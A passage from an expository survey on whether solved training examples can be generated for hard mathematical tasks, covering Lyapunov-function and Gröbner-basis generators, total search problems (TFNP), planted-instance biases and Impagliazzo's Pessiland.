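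They argue that a model which had only learned to reverse the generator would score close to zero on forward data, so the 73% score shows that their model learned more. This is reasonable evidence, but small systems often have simple Lyapunov functions, and a model allowed 50 guesses may find some of those without much insight into the system.

The 300 extra examples had a striking effect, given that they made up only 0.03% of the training data. Even 30 raised accuracy on barrier functions from 35% to 61%. One likely reason is that finding barrier functions is a slightly different task, which the backward data did not include. Adding 10,000 forward examples with Lyapunov functions raised the barrier score only to 38%. But once the training data includes examples from the forward generator, a high score on that generator's test set no longer shows that the model can handle unfamiliar systems.

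The comparison with sum-of-squares solvers has the same weakness as the one with Mathematica. The model with the supplement solved 99% of backward systems, and the researchers' own sum-of-squares solver, findlyap, solved 15%. The model solved 84% of 1,500 systems selected because the standard solver SOSTOOLS can handle them. Twenty-five master's students in mathematics, each given half an hour for three of these systems, solved 9%.

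Random systems favour neither side. Alfarano and colleagues generated 100,000 of each kind and removed those that a simple test showed to be unstable. LyZNet, in the table below, trains a separate neural network as $V$ for each system.

| Random systems | findlyap | LyZNet | Trained on forward barrier data | Trained on backward data with supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
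| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| Not polynomial, 2–3 equations | cannot handle | 3.5% | not tested | 12.7% |

Since nobody knows how many of the remaining systems are stable, 12% could be close to the maximum or far from it. The transformers clearly found more Lyapunov functions than the other methods. But for polynomial systems with two or three equations, backward data gave no real advantage over examples from a solver. Backward data helps with larger systems, for which the solver is too slow to produce examples, and with non-polynomial systems, which the solver cannot handle.

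Alfarano and colleagues then trained the model further on 1,000 of its own verified answers for random systems. Its success rate on new random systems rose from 11.7% to 13.5% for those with two or three equations and from 9.6% to 11.9% for those with up to five. Using 5,000 answers gave no further improvement and lowered accuracy on the forward Lyapunov test from 84% to 72%.

### Gröbner bases

A Gröbner basis is a rewritten version of a system of polynomial equations that has the same solutions but is easier to work with. Algorithms can always compute one, but in the worst case their running time grows doubly exponentially. *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) introduced a backward generator for training transformers on this task. *HATSolver* (2025), which uses the same method, describes how it starts from a random basis and mixes its equations in ways that one can undo. For example,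 take the basis

$$x - y = 0, \qquad y^2 - 1 = 0,$$

whose solutions are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Adding $x$ times the second equation to the first gives $xy^2 - y = 0$. Adding $y$ times this new equation to $y^2 - 1 = 0$ gives $xy^3 - 1 = 0$. The training problem is the pair

$$xy^3 - 1 = 0, \qquad xy^2 - y = 0,$$

which has the same two solutions, though this is no longer obvious.

In *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation*, Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon (2025) proved that data from this generator is "sufficiently general" to include a diverse range of bases, and proposed an extended version of the generator. The generated systems may still not resemble those in applications. Shafiq and colleagues note that they have biased lengths, and that most studies of machine learning for Gröbner bases train and test on random data from the same generator. No agreed collection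 of benchmark problems exists.

A verifier is also harder to build for Gröbner bases than for integrals. It is easy to check whether a set of polynomials is *a* Gröbner basis, but not whether it is one for the original system. Wrong answers can look plausible. In one case the correct basis was $x_0 - 9$ and $x_1$, but the transformer returned $x_0 - 9$ and $x_1 - 7$.

### Problems from outside the generator

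The most informative tests in these studies used problems that did not come from the training generator, such as examples labelled by a solver, random systems or published problems. For integration, Shafiq and colleagues point to a collection of more than 72,000 problems compiled for the integration program Rubi.

Some recent methods find Lyapunov functions without generated examples. In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) train a network by reinforcement learning on each new system. They look for local Lyapunov functions, which only need to work near the origin. Every system made by the generator of Alfarano and colleagues has a global Lyapunov function, so it provides no examples of systems that are stable only locally. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) also treats each system separately, using global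 optimization to find a formula.

In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) keep the backward data but correct it. They train a small language model to propose only the terms of a function, such as $x^2$ and $xy$, and leave the coefficients to an optimization program. After training on 30,000 generated examples, they run the model on new systems. Where the model fails, a search program adds, removes or swaps terms until it finds a function that works. They then train the model again with the 820 solutions recovered this way.

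Fu and colleagues tested their method on 600 generated systems of the kinds Alfarano and colleagues used, and on 109 systems from control engineering publications. The table shows how many were solved, with a limit of 300 seconds per system.

| Method | Generated, polynomial (400) | Generated, not polynomial (200) | Published (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | 81 | 60 | 41 |
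| SOSTOOLS | 174 | cannot handle | 68 |
| Fu and colleagues | 218 | 108 | 92 |

In Fu and colleagues' comparison, SOSTOOLS beats the 2024 transformer on both the polynomial and the published systems. This does not directly contradict the earlier results, because Fu and colleagues accept functions that satisfy the conditions within a bounded region, whereas the transformer was trained to find functions that satisfy them globally. Their checks also include numerical tests, so the accepted functions are not always formally proven.

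Many of the transformer's failures were due to wrong coefficients. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms in its answers but recomputed the coefficients, the number of generated systems solved rose from 141 to 263 out of 600, and the number of published systems solved rose from 41 to 59.

Before any training on generated examples, the language model could already propose suitable terms for 126 of the 600 generated systems and 78 of the 109 published ones. After the first round of this training, it succeeded on 297 and 85. The net gain was 36% of the generated systems it had initially failed on, but only 23% of the published ones. The language model may also have seen some of the published systems before, since its original training data could have included the papers and textbooks they come from.

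## Equal subset sums and Nash equilibria: tasks where a solution always exists

A dynamical system drawn at random may have no Lyapunov function. For some other search problems, a theorem guarantees that every instance has a solution, but the proof may give no practical way to find one.

### A guarantee that comes from counting

In any list of ten two-digit numbers, two different subsets must have the same sum. Ten numbers have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but no sum can exceed 10 × 99 = 990, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two subsets share a sum. This argument does not identify the two subsets, so finding them still requires a search. In the list 14, 23, 31, 38, 52, 67, 75, 83, 90 and 96, for example, 23 + 31 + 67 and 38 + 83 both equal 121.

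The same argument works for any $n$ positive whole numbers whose total is less than $2^n - 1$. There are $2^n$ subsets, counting the empty one, but only $2^n - 1$ possible sums, from 0 to $2^n - 2$. Sixty numbers of up to 16 digits meet this condition, because their total is below $6 \times 10^{17}$ and $2^{60}$ is above $10^{18}$. Checking a proposed pair of subsets takes only additions and one comparison, so it is as easy as checking a subset-sum solution.

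The counting argument also leads to a slow algorithm, which *A Faster Algorithm for Pigeonhole Equal Sums* (2024) mentions as the simplest approach. The algorithm splits the range of possible sums in half and counts the subsets whose sums fall in each half. At least one half must contain more subsets than sums, so the algorithm keeps that half and repeats. After about $n$ rounds, only one sum remains, and at least two subsets have that sum. Each count takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps. *New Algorithms for Pigeonhole Equal Subset Sum* (Jin, Williams and Zhang, 2025) reduced the total time to about $2^{n/3}$. According to *Improved Quantum Algorithms for Subset Sum and k-SUM* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), no faster method is known, even for quantum computers. Apart from polynomial factors, $2^{n/3}$ is about a million steps for 60 numbers and $10^{30}$ for 300, so labelling examples with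 a solver works only for short lists.

Equal subset sums are easier to find in long lists of small numbers. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (Czyżewska, Drabik and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent algorithm by Bhati and colleagues that takes subexponential time when the list has many more numbers than each number has bits. The algorithm divides the list into blocks, collects some subset sums from each block and merges the blocks in pairs. At each merge it keeps a group of sums that leave the same remainder when divided by a power of two, and this power grows until two of the sums must be equal. A generator of hard instances therefore has to draw numbers with roughly as many bits as the list has entries.

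### TFNP and its subclasses

TFNP, short for "total function NP", is the class of search problems in which every instance has a solution, solutions have length at most polynomial in the length of the instance, and a verifier can check them in polynomial time. Equal sums guarantees a solution only for lists with a small enough total, but it still belongs to TFNP because the verifier can add up the numbers and accept any answer when the total is too large.

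Nobody has found a problem in TFNP to which all the others reduce. Christos Papadimitriou therefore proposed sorting the problems by the kind of theorem that guarantees a solution (Roughgarden, 2017, *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*). Each subclass contains the problems that reduce to one defining task.

| Class | Why a solution exists | Defining task |
|---|---|---|
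| PPP | Pigeonhole principle | Given a circuit with equally many input and output bits, find two inputs with the same output or one input whose output is all zeros |
| PWPP | Pigeonhole principle with at least twice as many pigeons as holes | Given a circuit with fewer output bits than input bits, find two inputs with the same output |
| PLS | A finite series of improvements must stop | Given a rule that replaces candidates with better ones, find a candidate that it cannot improve |
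| PPAD | A directed path that starts somewhere must end somewhere | Given rules for the next and previous point on each path, and one starting point, find another end of a path |

Equal sums is in PPP because a circuit can take a subset as input and output its sum plus one. The output is never zero, so any solution must be two subsets with the same sum. Papadimitriou conjectured that the problem is PPP-complete, meaning every problem in PPP reduces to it.

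A typical PLS problem is to find a delivery route that no swap of two stops would shorten. One can start with any route and keep making swaps that shorten it. The process must end because there are finitely many routes, but it may take exponentially many swaps. In PPAD, one can likewise follow a path from its known start, but the path may pass through exponentially many points.

The best-known problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player picks a strategy, and tables give both players' payoffs for every combination. A mixed strategy chooses among these strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can increase their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each strategy with probability 1/3. To check a proposed equilibrium,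 one calculates what each single strategy would earn against the opponent's mixed strategy and confirms that none earns more than the player's proposed mixed strategy.

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. In a series of papers, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen and Deng, showed that finding one in general two-player games is PPAD-complete. Their proof turns any instance of the path problem into a game in which every equilibrium simulates, gate by gate, the circuits that describe the path.

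### Why a total problem is probably not NP-hard

Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved that if any problem in TFNP is NP-hard, then NP = coNP. Suppose that SAT reduces to a problem in TFNP. The reduction consists of two efficient programs:

- $A$ turns each formula $\varphi$ into an instance $A(\varphi)$ of the total problem.
- $B$ turns any solution of $A(\varphi)$ into a satisfying assignment for $\varphi$, or outputs "no" if $\varphi$ has none.

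If a formula $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, $A(\varphi)$ still has some solution $y$, because every instance has one, and $B$ outputs "no" on $y$. This makes $y$ a short certificate that $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. A verifier can compute $A(\varphi)$, check that $y$ solves it and run $B$ to confirm the "no". A satisfiable formula cannot pass this test, because $B$ would turn every solution into a satisfying assignment. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have such a certificate, so NP would equal coNP. If a reduction solves several instances in turn, the certificate can list all their solutions.

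Jin and colleagues note that the equal sums problem is NP-complete without the condition on the total, when some lists have no solution. The condition guarantees a solution, so the problem cannot then be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

The theorem that Yehuda and colleagues used against complete samplers concerns NP-hard problems with "no" labels, so it does not apply here. Researchers have to work out separately for each total problem whether people can generate representative solved examples.

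### Generating instances with their solutions

Some total problems are easy, such as finding a prime between $N$ and $2N$, where one always exists. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Total Search Problems in ZPP* that one can find such a prime by testing random numbers in that range, much as RSA key generation does. The best known method without randomness or unproven assumptions takes about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, which is exponential in the number of digits. With the randomized method, solver labelling produces representative examples for any distribution of $N$.

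**Equal sums.** To plant a solution, a generator can draw $n$ random numbers between 1 and some bound $M$, and assign each to the first subset, the second subset or neither, with equal probability. It then changes the last number assigned to either subset so that the two sums are equal, and starts again if the new value is out of range. For sixty numbers, about one attempt in nine succeeds. Every valid combination of a list and a pair of subsets is equally likely, which gives the same size bias as in planted formulas.

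This can skew the instances. Among lists of four numbers with a total below 15, the list 1, 2, 4, 7 has one solution, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The list 3, 3, 3, 3 has nine, because there are six ways to match two single numbers and three ways to split the list into two pairs. Planting therefore produces the second list nine times as often as the first.

For long random lists, the skew is small. The number of solutions is then roughly proportional to

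$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}},$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the numbers in the list. This varies little from one random list to the next, so planting only slightly favours lists of smaller numbers. For sixty numbers drawn uniformly below $10^{16}$, $\chi^2$ is about 0.003, and a model's error rates on planted and random lists can differ by at most about 0.03.

Planting underrepresents lists with few solutions. Jin and colleagues use a lemma from the 2024 paper to show that these lists resemble the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...). Suppose the numbers are in increasing order and no shorter initial part of the list already meets the counting condition. Let $F$ be the number of subsets minus the number of distinct sums. Then the $i$-th number is at most $F$ above $2^{i-1}$ and at most $i \cdot F$ below it. For example, the list 1, 2, 4, 7 has 16 subsets and 15 distinct sums, so $F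 = 1$. When $F$ is small, a special algorithm solves these lists in about $\sqrt{F}$ steps, ignoring polynomial factors. The lists that planting underrepresents most are therefore among the easiest to solve, at least for an algorithm designed for them.

**One-way permutations.** If $f$ is a permutation of the $n$-bit strings, every $y$ has exactly one $x$ with $f(x) = y$, so finding it is a total problem. Powers modulo a prime behave similarly. Modulo 11, the powers $2^1, 2^2, \dots, 2^{10}$ leave the remainders

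$$2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1,$$

which include each number from 1 to 10 once. Given the remainder 3, the task is to find the exponent 8, known as a discrete logarithm. For suitable large primes, nobody knows an efficient method on an ordinary computer.

Hubáček, Kamath and colleagues, in *On Average-Case Hardness in TFNP from One-Way Functions*, describe Papadimitriou's way of turning inversion into a PPP problem. To invert $f$ at $y$, one defines the circuit

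$$C(x) = f(x) \oplus y,$$

which compares $f(x)$ with $y$ bit by bit. No two inputs give the same output, and the output is all zeros only if $f(x) = y$. The only solution is therefore the $x$ that one is looking for.

One can again make solved examples by drawing a random $x$ and computing $f(x)$, and every $y$ is equally likely. As with factoring, if $f$ is one-way, an efficient learner cannot learn to invert it even from these perfectly representative examples.

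**Hash collisions.** A hash function compresses its input, so some pairs of inputs must share an output, which is called a collision. Hubáček and colleagues note that a function from $n$ bits to $n-1$ bits has at least $2^{n-1}$ colliding pairs. These pairs can still be hard to find. Whether anyone can generate a hash function together with a known collision depends on the function's design.

One design uses discrete logarithms. It fixes a prime $p$ and two numbers $g$ and $u$, where $u$ is a power of $g$, and hashes a pair of numbers as

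$$h(a, b) = g^a u^b \bmod p.$$

With $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $u = 9$, the exponents run from 0 to 10, so 121 inputs share 11 outputs. If someone chose $u$ by computing $2^5 = 32$, which leaves remainder 9, they know that increasing $a$ by 5 and reducing $b$ by 1 does not change the output. They can therefore immediately produce a collision such as $h(1,3) = h(6,2) = 9$. Anyone else who finds a collision can calculate the secret exponent from it, so finding collisions is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. A generator can pick a random exponent $s$, set $u = g^s$ and output the function with a collision. These examples are representative because $u$ has exactly the same distribution as a random power of $g$ picked without knowing the exponent.

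Hsiao and Reyzin, in *Finding Collisions on a Public Road*, distinguish hash functions whose random setup choices can be public from those whose choices must stay secret. The discrete-logarithm design can use public choices because people can pick $u$ directly, so that nobody knows a collision. Designs based on factoring need secret choices because whoever multiplies the primes knows the factors and can use them to make collisions.

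Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 have no such parameters, but one could get many instances by requiring both inputs to begin with a given random prefix. The only known way to produce a prefix together with a collision is to search for one, which takes about $2^{128}$ evaluations. A trainer could keep only the first 40 bits of the output and find collisions in about a million evaluations, but success on this shortened version would be weak evidence about the full one.

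Zero-sum games can be solved efficiently, so one can compute equilibria to label examples from any distribution of them. For general two-player games with $n$ strategies per player, exhaustive search can find an approximate equilibrium in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is slower than polynomial time but faster than exponential. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a fixed amount by switching strategies. No known algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in subexponential time in the worst case.

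A generator can also plant an equilibrium in a game. Suppose the chosen equilibrium has each player play each of their first two strategies half the time. Against Bob's mixture, Alice's three strategies earn 6, 4 and 9 on average. The generator adds 2 to all her payoffs for the second strategy, so that it ties with the first, and subtracts 4 from all her payoffs for the third, so that she has no reason to switch to it. It then adjusts Bob's payoffs in the same way. In the finished game, strategies outside the equilibrium tend to have lower payoffs than those in it, so a model could learn to look for high payoffs instead of solving the game.

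The bias is easiest to calculate for pure equilibria, in which each player always uses the same strategy. A game with independent random payoffs has one pure equilibrium on average, but about 37% of large random games have none. A generator that draws random games around a planted pure equilibrium never produces games without one, and the usual size bias makes it produce games with several too often. A model's error rates on planted and random games could therefore differ by as much as 0.37. The planted games are also easy to solve, because if each player has $n$ strategies, one can find the pure equilibria by checking all $n^2$ pairs.

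Planting mixed equilibria avoids this shortcut, but it still oversamples games with many equilibria and requires the programmer to decide how many strategies each player mixes. PPAD-completeness does not show that the resulting games are hard, because the games in the completeness proof simulate circuits, and a generator that draws random payoffs is very unlikely to produce similar ones.

### Evidence for hardness on average

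Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument implies that we should not expect to derive the hardness of TFNP from P ≠ NP with an ordinary reduction. Most of the evidence for hardness comes from cryptography instead. PPP is hard on average if one-way permutations exist, and PWPP is hard on average if collision-resistant hash functions exist. Since 2015, researchers have derived the hardness of PPAD from stronger assumptions, first from a powerful form of program obfuscation and later from assumptions used in public-key encryption.

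These proofs show hardness for UEoPL, a much smaller class than PPAD. In its defining task, a score rises at every step along a single path, and a solver must find the end of the path or evidence that the instance breaks these rules. PPAD, PLS and PPP all contain UEoPL, so they are hard whenever it is.

Nobody has shown that one-way functions alone make any of the standard subclasses of TFNP hard, even in the worst case. Average-case hardness in NP is enough to make TFNP as a whole hard, with some qualifications. Hubáček and colleagues explain why the subclasses are more difficult. Suppose $f$ maps $n$-bit strings to $(n+1)$-bit strings. At least half of the longer strings are not outputs of $f$, so finding an $x$ with $f(x) = y$ is not a total problem. A total problem built from $y$ must have a solution even when no such $x$ exists. But it usually also has a solution that does not help to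 find $x$ when $x$ does exist, and a solver may return that one.

They used this to rule out a class of simple constructions that treat the one-way function as a black box. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a broader class, but only for reductions that call the solver once and do not evaluate $f$ beforehand. The general conjecture that no black-box construction works remains open.

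In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (November 2026), Fleming, Göös and colleagues studied an intermediate setting in which everyone can query the same random function, called a random oracle. The oracle is one-way, but public-key encryption cannot be built from it in a black-box way. Researchers already knew that PPP, PWPP and PLS are hard on average in this setting. The paper proves the same for PPAD, a long-standing open problem. An efficient procedure generates the instances, and any solver that makes only polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of success. In the proof, the oracle labels the points of a large network, and the solver must find a group of connected points whose labels satisfy a given condition.

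Earlier proofs relied on UEoPL, but this one could not. Fleming and colleagues show that UEoPL instances can be solved with polynomially many queries, with probability at least 2/3, whatever efficient procedure generates them. UEoPL can still be hard, because the solver may need an enormous amount of computation between queries. If counting the satisfying assignments of formulas is hard on average, then UEoPL is hard in this setting too.

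A random oracle is an idealization, and hardness relative to one does not in general carry over to real hash functions. Within the model, though, the PPAD result also limits generators. The oracle alone determines the instance, so nobody can choose a solution first and build the instance around it. A generator that output a solution after polynomially many queries would be a solver of the kind the theorem rules out. Inverting a one-way permutation is also total and hard on average, yet anyone can produce perfect solved examples of it, so totality does not determine whether such examples can be made.

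## Tasks that can be checked but not sampled with solutions

In the random-oracle model, no efficient generator can output hard instances of the PPAD problem together with their solutions. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes Pessiland, a possible world in which the same would be true of every NP problem that is hard on average.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

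According to an anecdote, the young Gauss annoyed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. In Impagliazzo's fictional sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, takes revenge by looking for problems that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must later present an answer to the class, so he needs problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whether he succeeds depends on which of Impagliazzo's five worlds he lives in.

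| World | What is true there | Can Grouse quickly find problems too hard for Gauss? | Can he also present the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | no | – |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | no | – |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | yes | no |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | yes | yes |
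| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | yes | yes |

In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that he cannot solve in a month. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. Someone training a model on such problems would have plenty of instances and a way to check solutions, but no solutions to train on.

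### Running a sampler backwards

Grouse's difficulty follows from the equivalence between one-way functions and generators of hard solved instances. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient inverter can take almost any instance $x$ produced by an efficient sampler and find random bits that make the sampler output $x$. Rerunning the sampler on those bits gives a correct solution, though it may differ from the original one. For example, a sampler for subset sum might plant the subset 23 + 31 + 67 in the list 14, 23, 31, 38, 52 and 67, and output the list with the target 121. The inverter might find random bits for which the sampler plants 31 + 38 + 52, which also totals 121.

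This limits how representative solved examples can be. Suppose the inverter fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of the sampler's instances, and the sampler's distribution of instances differs from the target distribution by at most $\delta$. This method then fails on at most a share $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the target instances. If every efficient algorithm fails on at least 30% of the target, $\delta$ must be at least $0.3 - \varepsilon$. Without one-way functions, $\varepsilon$ can be smaller than $1/q(n)$ for any chosen polynomial $q$, so the examples cannot be representative. (Strictly speaking, the absence of one-way functions guarantees such an inverter only for infinitely many input lengths, not for all.)

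The argument also covers yes/no labels, since any random bits that lead to $x$ also produce its correct label. It still holds if the sampler makes occasional mistakes. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam cite a result of Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin that, without one-way functions, one can efficiently choose nearly uniformly at random among all the strings of random bits that lead to $x$. The label found this way is wrong about as often as the sampler's own labels.

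Only efficient samplers are subject to this argument. In Pessiland, people could still get solved examples from a slow solver, at the usual cost.

### A world with only a checker

Pessiland exists relative to an oracle. Hoeteck Wee published the construction in 2006, building on unpublished work by Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich, and *Quantum Pessiland* describes it. Everyone can consult two black boxes. One solves every problem that an ordinary computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every NP problem that does not involve the other box. The other checks values of a random permutation $\pi$ of the strings of each length. Given two strings $u$ and $v$, it reports whether $\pi(u) = v$.

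The task is to find $u$ when given $v$. A solution always exists, and checking it takes one query. But the only way to find it is to try one candidate after another. For 100-bit strings, a billion queries succeed with probability below $10^{-21}$.

Generating solved examples poses the same problem, because it also requires finding a matching pair. Here, unlike with a one-way permutation, nobody can calculate $v$ from $u$.

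One-way functions do not exist in this world because efficient programs can make almost no use of the checker. The checker returns "no" to practically every query, except on very short strings, which a program can tabulate in full. A program therefore behaves almost exactly as it would if the checker always returned "no", and the first box can invert this simplified version of the program.

The 2026 paper extends this to quantum computers by considering one-way puzzles, in which a quantum computer generates a puzzle with an answer and nobody else can efficiently find a valid answer. Relative to the paper's oracle, inverting $\pi$ is hard on average even for quantum computers, but an ordinary computer can break every one-way puzzle. Quantum generators would therefore not help produce hard solved examples.

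The result still holds if the generator receives an $n$-bit hint that depends on $\pi$ and may contain some matching pairs. The proof uses a procedure that searches for the pairs a generator relies on and finds at most about $n$ of them on average, even for the most useful hint. Given a list of these pairs, one can closely imitate the generator without consulting the checker.

### Instances that always have solutions

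To make sure his problems are solvable, Grouse could either generate each one together with a solution or choose a type of problem that always has one. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that if NP is hard on average, at least one of these approaches yields hard problems. In other words, either one-way functions exist or some problem in TFNP is hard on average. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so some problem in TFNP must be hard on average there.

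Their proof uses interactive puzzles, in which a challenger and a solver exchange messages. The challenger sends only random strings, and anyone can efficiently check who won. A solver with unlimited computing power almost always wins, but an efficient one almost never does. The proof turns a hard NP problem into a puzzle that always has a winning answer:

1. **Many instances at once.** The challenger sends many random instances, and the solver must solve at least a third of them. About half have solutions, since otherwise one could do better than guessing by always giving the more common yes/no answer. A third is therefore almost always possible, but an unlucky draw may still contain too few solvable instances.
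2. **Pads.** To remove this exception, the solver first sends several strings called pads. When the challenge $r$ arrives, the solver may answer $r \oplus z$ instead, for any one of the pads $z$. If a share $1/n$ of all challenges has no winning answer, and the challenges and the number of pads both have length $\ell$, random pads fail for some challenge with probability at most $2^\ell \cdot n^{-\ell}$. For $n = 10$ and $\ell = 20$ this is about $10^{-14}$. Some set of pads therefore works for every challenge, but the puzzle now has three messages instead of two.
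3. **Reversing the order.** To get back to two messages, the challenger sends a long list of challenges first. The solver then replies with one set of pads and an answer to each challenge.

The result is a total search problem. An instance is a list of random challenges, and a solution is a set of pads with accepted answers. Every instance has a solution because some set of pads works for all challenges.

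The third step could make the puzzle easy, because the solver can now choose the pads after seeing the challenges. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam show that the puzzle does not become easy if one-way functions do not exist. Suppose an efficient solver $A$ could win the two-message puzzle. To win the three-message puzzle, a second solver runs $A$ on made-up challenges and sends the pads $A$ returns. When the real challenge arrives, the second solver uses an inverter to find another list that contains this challenge and for which $A$ would have returned the same pads. It then sends $A$'s answer to the real challenge.

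The inverter is reliable only on typical inputs, so the choice of pads must not depend too much on any one challenge. If the pads have $a$ bits in total and the list contains $m$ challenges, fixing the pads changes the distribution of an average challenge by at most about $\sqrt{a/m}$. With 1,000 bits of pads and 100,000 challenges, the bound is 0.1, and a longer list can make it as small as needed.

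The theorem assumes an NP problem that is hard at every sufficiently large input length, but it guarantees a TFNP problem that is hard only at infinitely many lengths. In another version, the TFNP problem is hard at every sufficiently large length, but the alternative is a function that is one-way only at infinitely many lengths.

In Pessiland, then, solved examples are scarce even when every instance is known to be solvable. A generator can produce any number of instances of the total problem, each of which has a solution, but it does not produce the solutions.

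### Easy learning without hard examples

Although Pessiland has no general method for solving NP problems, learning would be easy there. In *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) considered a learner who sees labelled examples of an unknown function and must predict the labels of new inputs. One efficient process picks the function at random, and another picks the inputs. Every function has a short description from which its labels can be computed quickly. They proved that if no efficient learner can predict such functions, one-way functions exist. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so an efficient learner succeeds there.

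The reason is again inversion. A procedure can pick a function and some inputs, then output the labelled examples. Inverting this procedure gives the description of a function that fits all the examples. If descriptions have 1,000 bits, about 70,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that any function that fits them all is at least 99% accurate on new inputs. Impagliazzo noted that, given the program that generates the data, an inverter would also make it possible to compress the data almost as far as is theoretically possible.

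If one-way functions exist, anyone can generate perfect solved examples of some hard tasks, but no efficient learner can learn those tasks from them. If one-way functions don't exist, efficient learners are powerful, but nobody can efficiently generate representative solved examples of a hard task. In both cases, as with factoring, an efficient generator and an efficient learner would together solve the task.

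Solved examples from elsewhere would not necessarily make Pessiland's hard problems learnable, because the theorem of Blum and colleagues covers only functions that a fast program with a short description can compute. A problem that is hard on average even with advice has no such program, whatever the training data. Inverting the permutation in *Quantum Pessiland* is such a problem. A lack of examples can be the main obstacle only if a good model exists but is hard to find.

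### How close researchers are to ruling out Pessiland

To rule out Pessiland, one would have to prove that hardness on average in NP implies one-way functions. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, reduced this question to a gap between two numbers. They consider the task of estimating, from labelled examples, how short a program can be and still predict the labels. An algorithm for this task must tell two cases apart:

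- A fast program of length $s$ predicts almost all labels correctly.
- No program of length up to $\sigma s$ does noticeably better than guessing.

The larger the factor $\sigma$, the easier the task. Its difficulty also depends on $\ell$, which is roughly how many bits of outside help a sampler needs to produce one example. For example, if the labels come from a random function, $\ell$ is 1, because the sampler can pick the input by itself and needs help only with the label.

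For large constant $\ell$, Hirahara and Nanashima prove two equivalences:

- NP is hard on average if and only if the task is hard on average for $\sigma = \ell^{1-o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that approaches zero as $\ell$ grows.
- One-way functions exist, at least in the version that is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, if and only if the task is hard on average for $\sigma = C\ell$, where $C$ is a constant.

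Pessiland therefore exists if and only if the task is hard for the first factor and easy for the second. Earlier methods gave only $\ell^\alpha$, for some small constant $\alpha$, in place of the first factor. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $\ell$ were $10^6$, $\ell^\alpha$ would be about 4, while the second factor would be at least on the order of a million.

*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* first appeared in April 2026 with a flaw in one of its lemmas. The revised version recovers the main result with a simpler proof, but for constant $\ell$ instead of slowly growing $\ell$.

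The remaining gap may be much harder to close than its size suggests. The first equivalence relies on an NP-hardness result that cannot reach the factor $C\ell$ unless every problem in NP has short interactive proofs for its "no" instances, which most theorists doubt. The same obstacle blocks any reduction that fixes all its questions to the inverter in advance. Hirahara and Nanashima consider reductions that choose each question based on earlier answers, as some learning algorithms do, more promising. Wee's oracle also rules out any proof that would work relative to every oracle, but the new hardness result already uses a technique that does not work relative to every oracle.

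A proof that Pessiland does not exist would show that if some NP problem is hard on average, then some problem, not necessarily the same one, has an efficient generator of hard solved examples. Even such a proof would therefore not provide solved examples for every hard problem.

### Sets that efficient generators miss

In Pessiland, it is easy to generate instances but not their solutions. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study a case where even the instances cannot be generated efficiently. They call a set evasive if every efficient generator's outputs fall mostly outside it, and conjecture that membership in some evasive sets is easy to check.

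For any set, a generator can output a few members that are built into its code. A circuit with $s$ gates can store about $s/n$ members that are $n$ bits long, so the definition ignores a limited number of members. A distribution $D$ $(\varepsilon, k)$-misses a set $H$ if, for some list of $k$ strings, $D$ produces members of $H$ that are not on the list with probability below $\varepsilon$. The set is evasive if every distribution that a circuit of size $s$ can generate $(\varepsilon, k)$-misses it, with small $\varepsilon$ and with $k$ not much larger than $s$.

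For example, suppose $H$ contains each 100-bit string with probability $2^{-50}$. Then $H$ has about $10^{15}$ members, but finding one by testing random strings takes about $10^{15}$ attempts. A circuit with a million gates could store about 10,000 members, or one in a hundred billion.

Blanc and colleagues prove that evasive sets exist by showing that a random set is almost certainly evasive. But a random set has no short description, and so no quick test for membership. They conjecture that there is also an *explicit* evasive set, with these properties:

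- A circuit of polynomial size can test whether a string is a member.
- The number of members grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.
- Every generator of polynomial size $(\varepsilon, k)$-misses the set, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as $1/p(n)$ for any polynomial $p$, and $k$ is polynomial in $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

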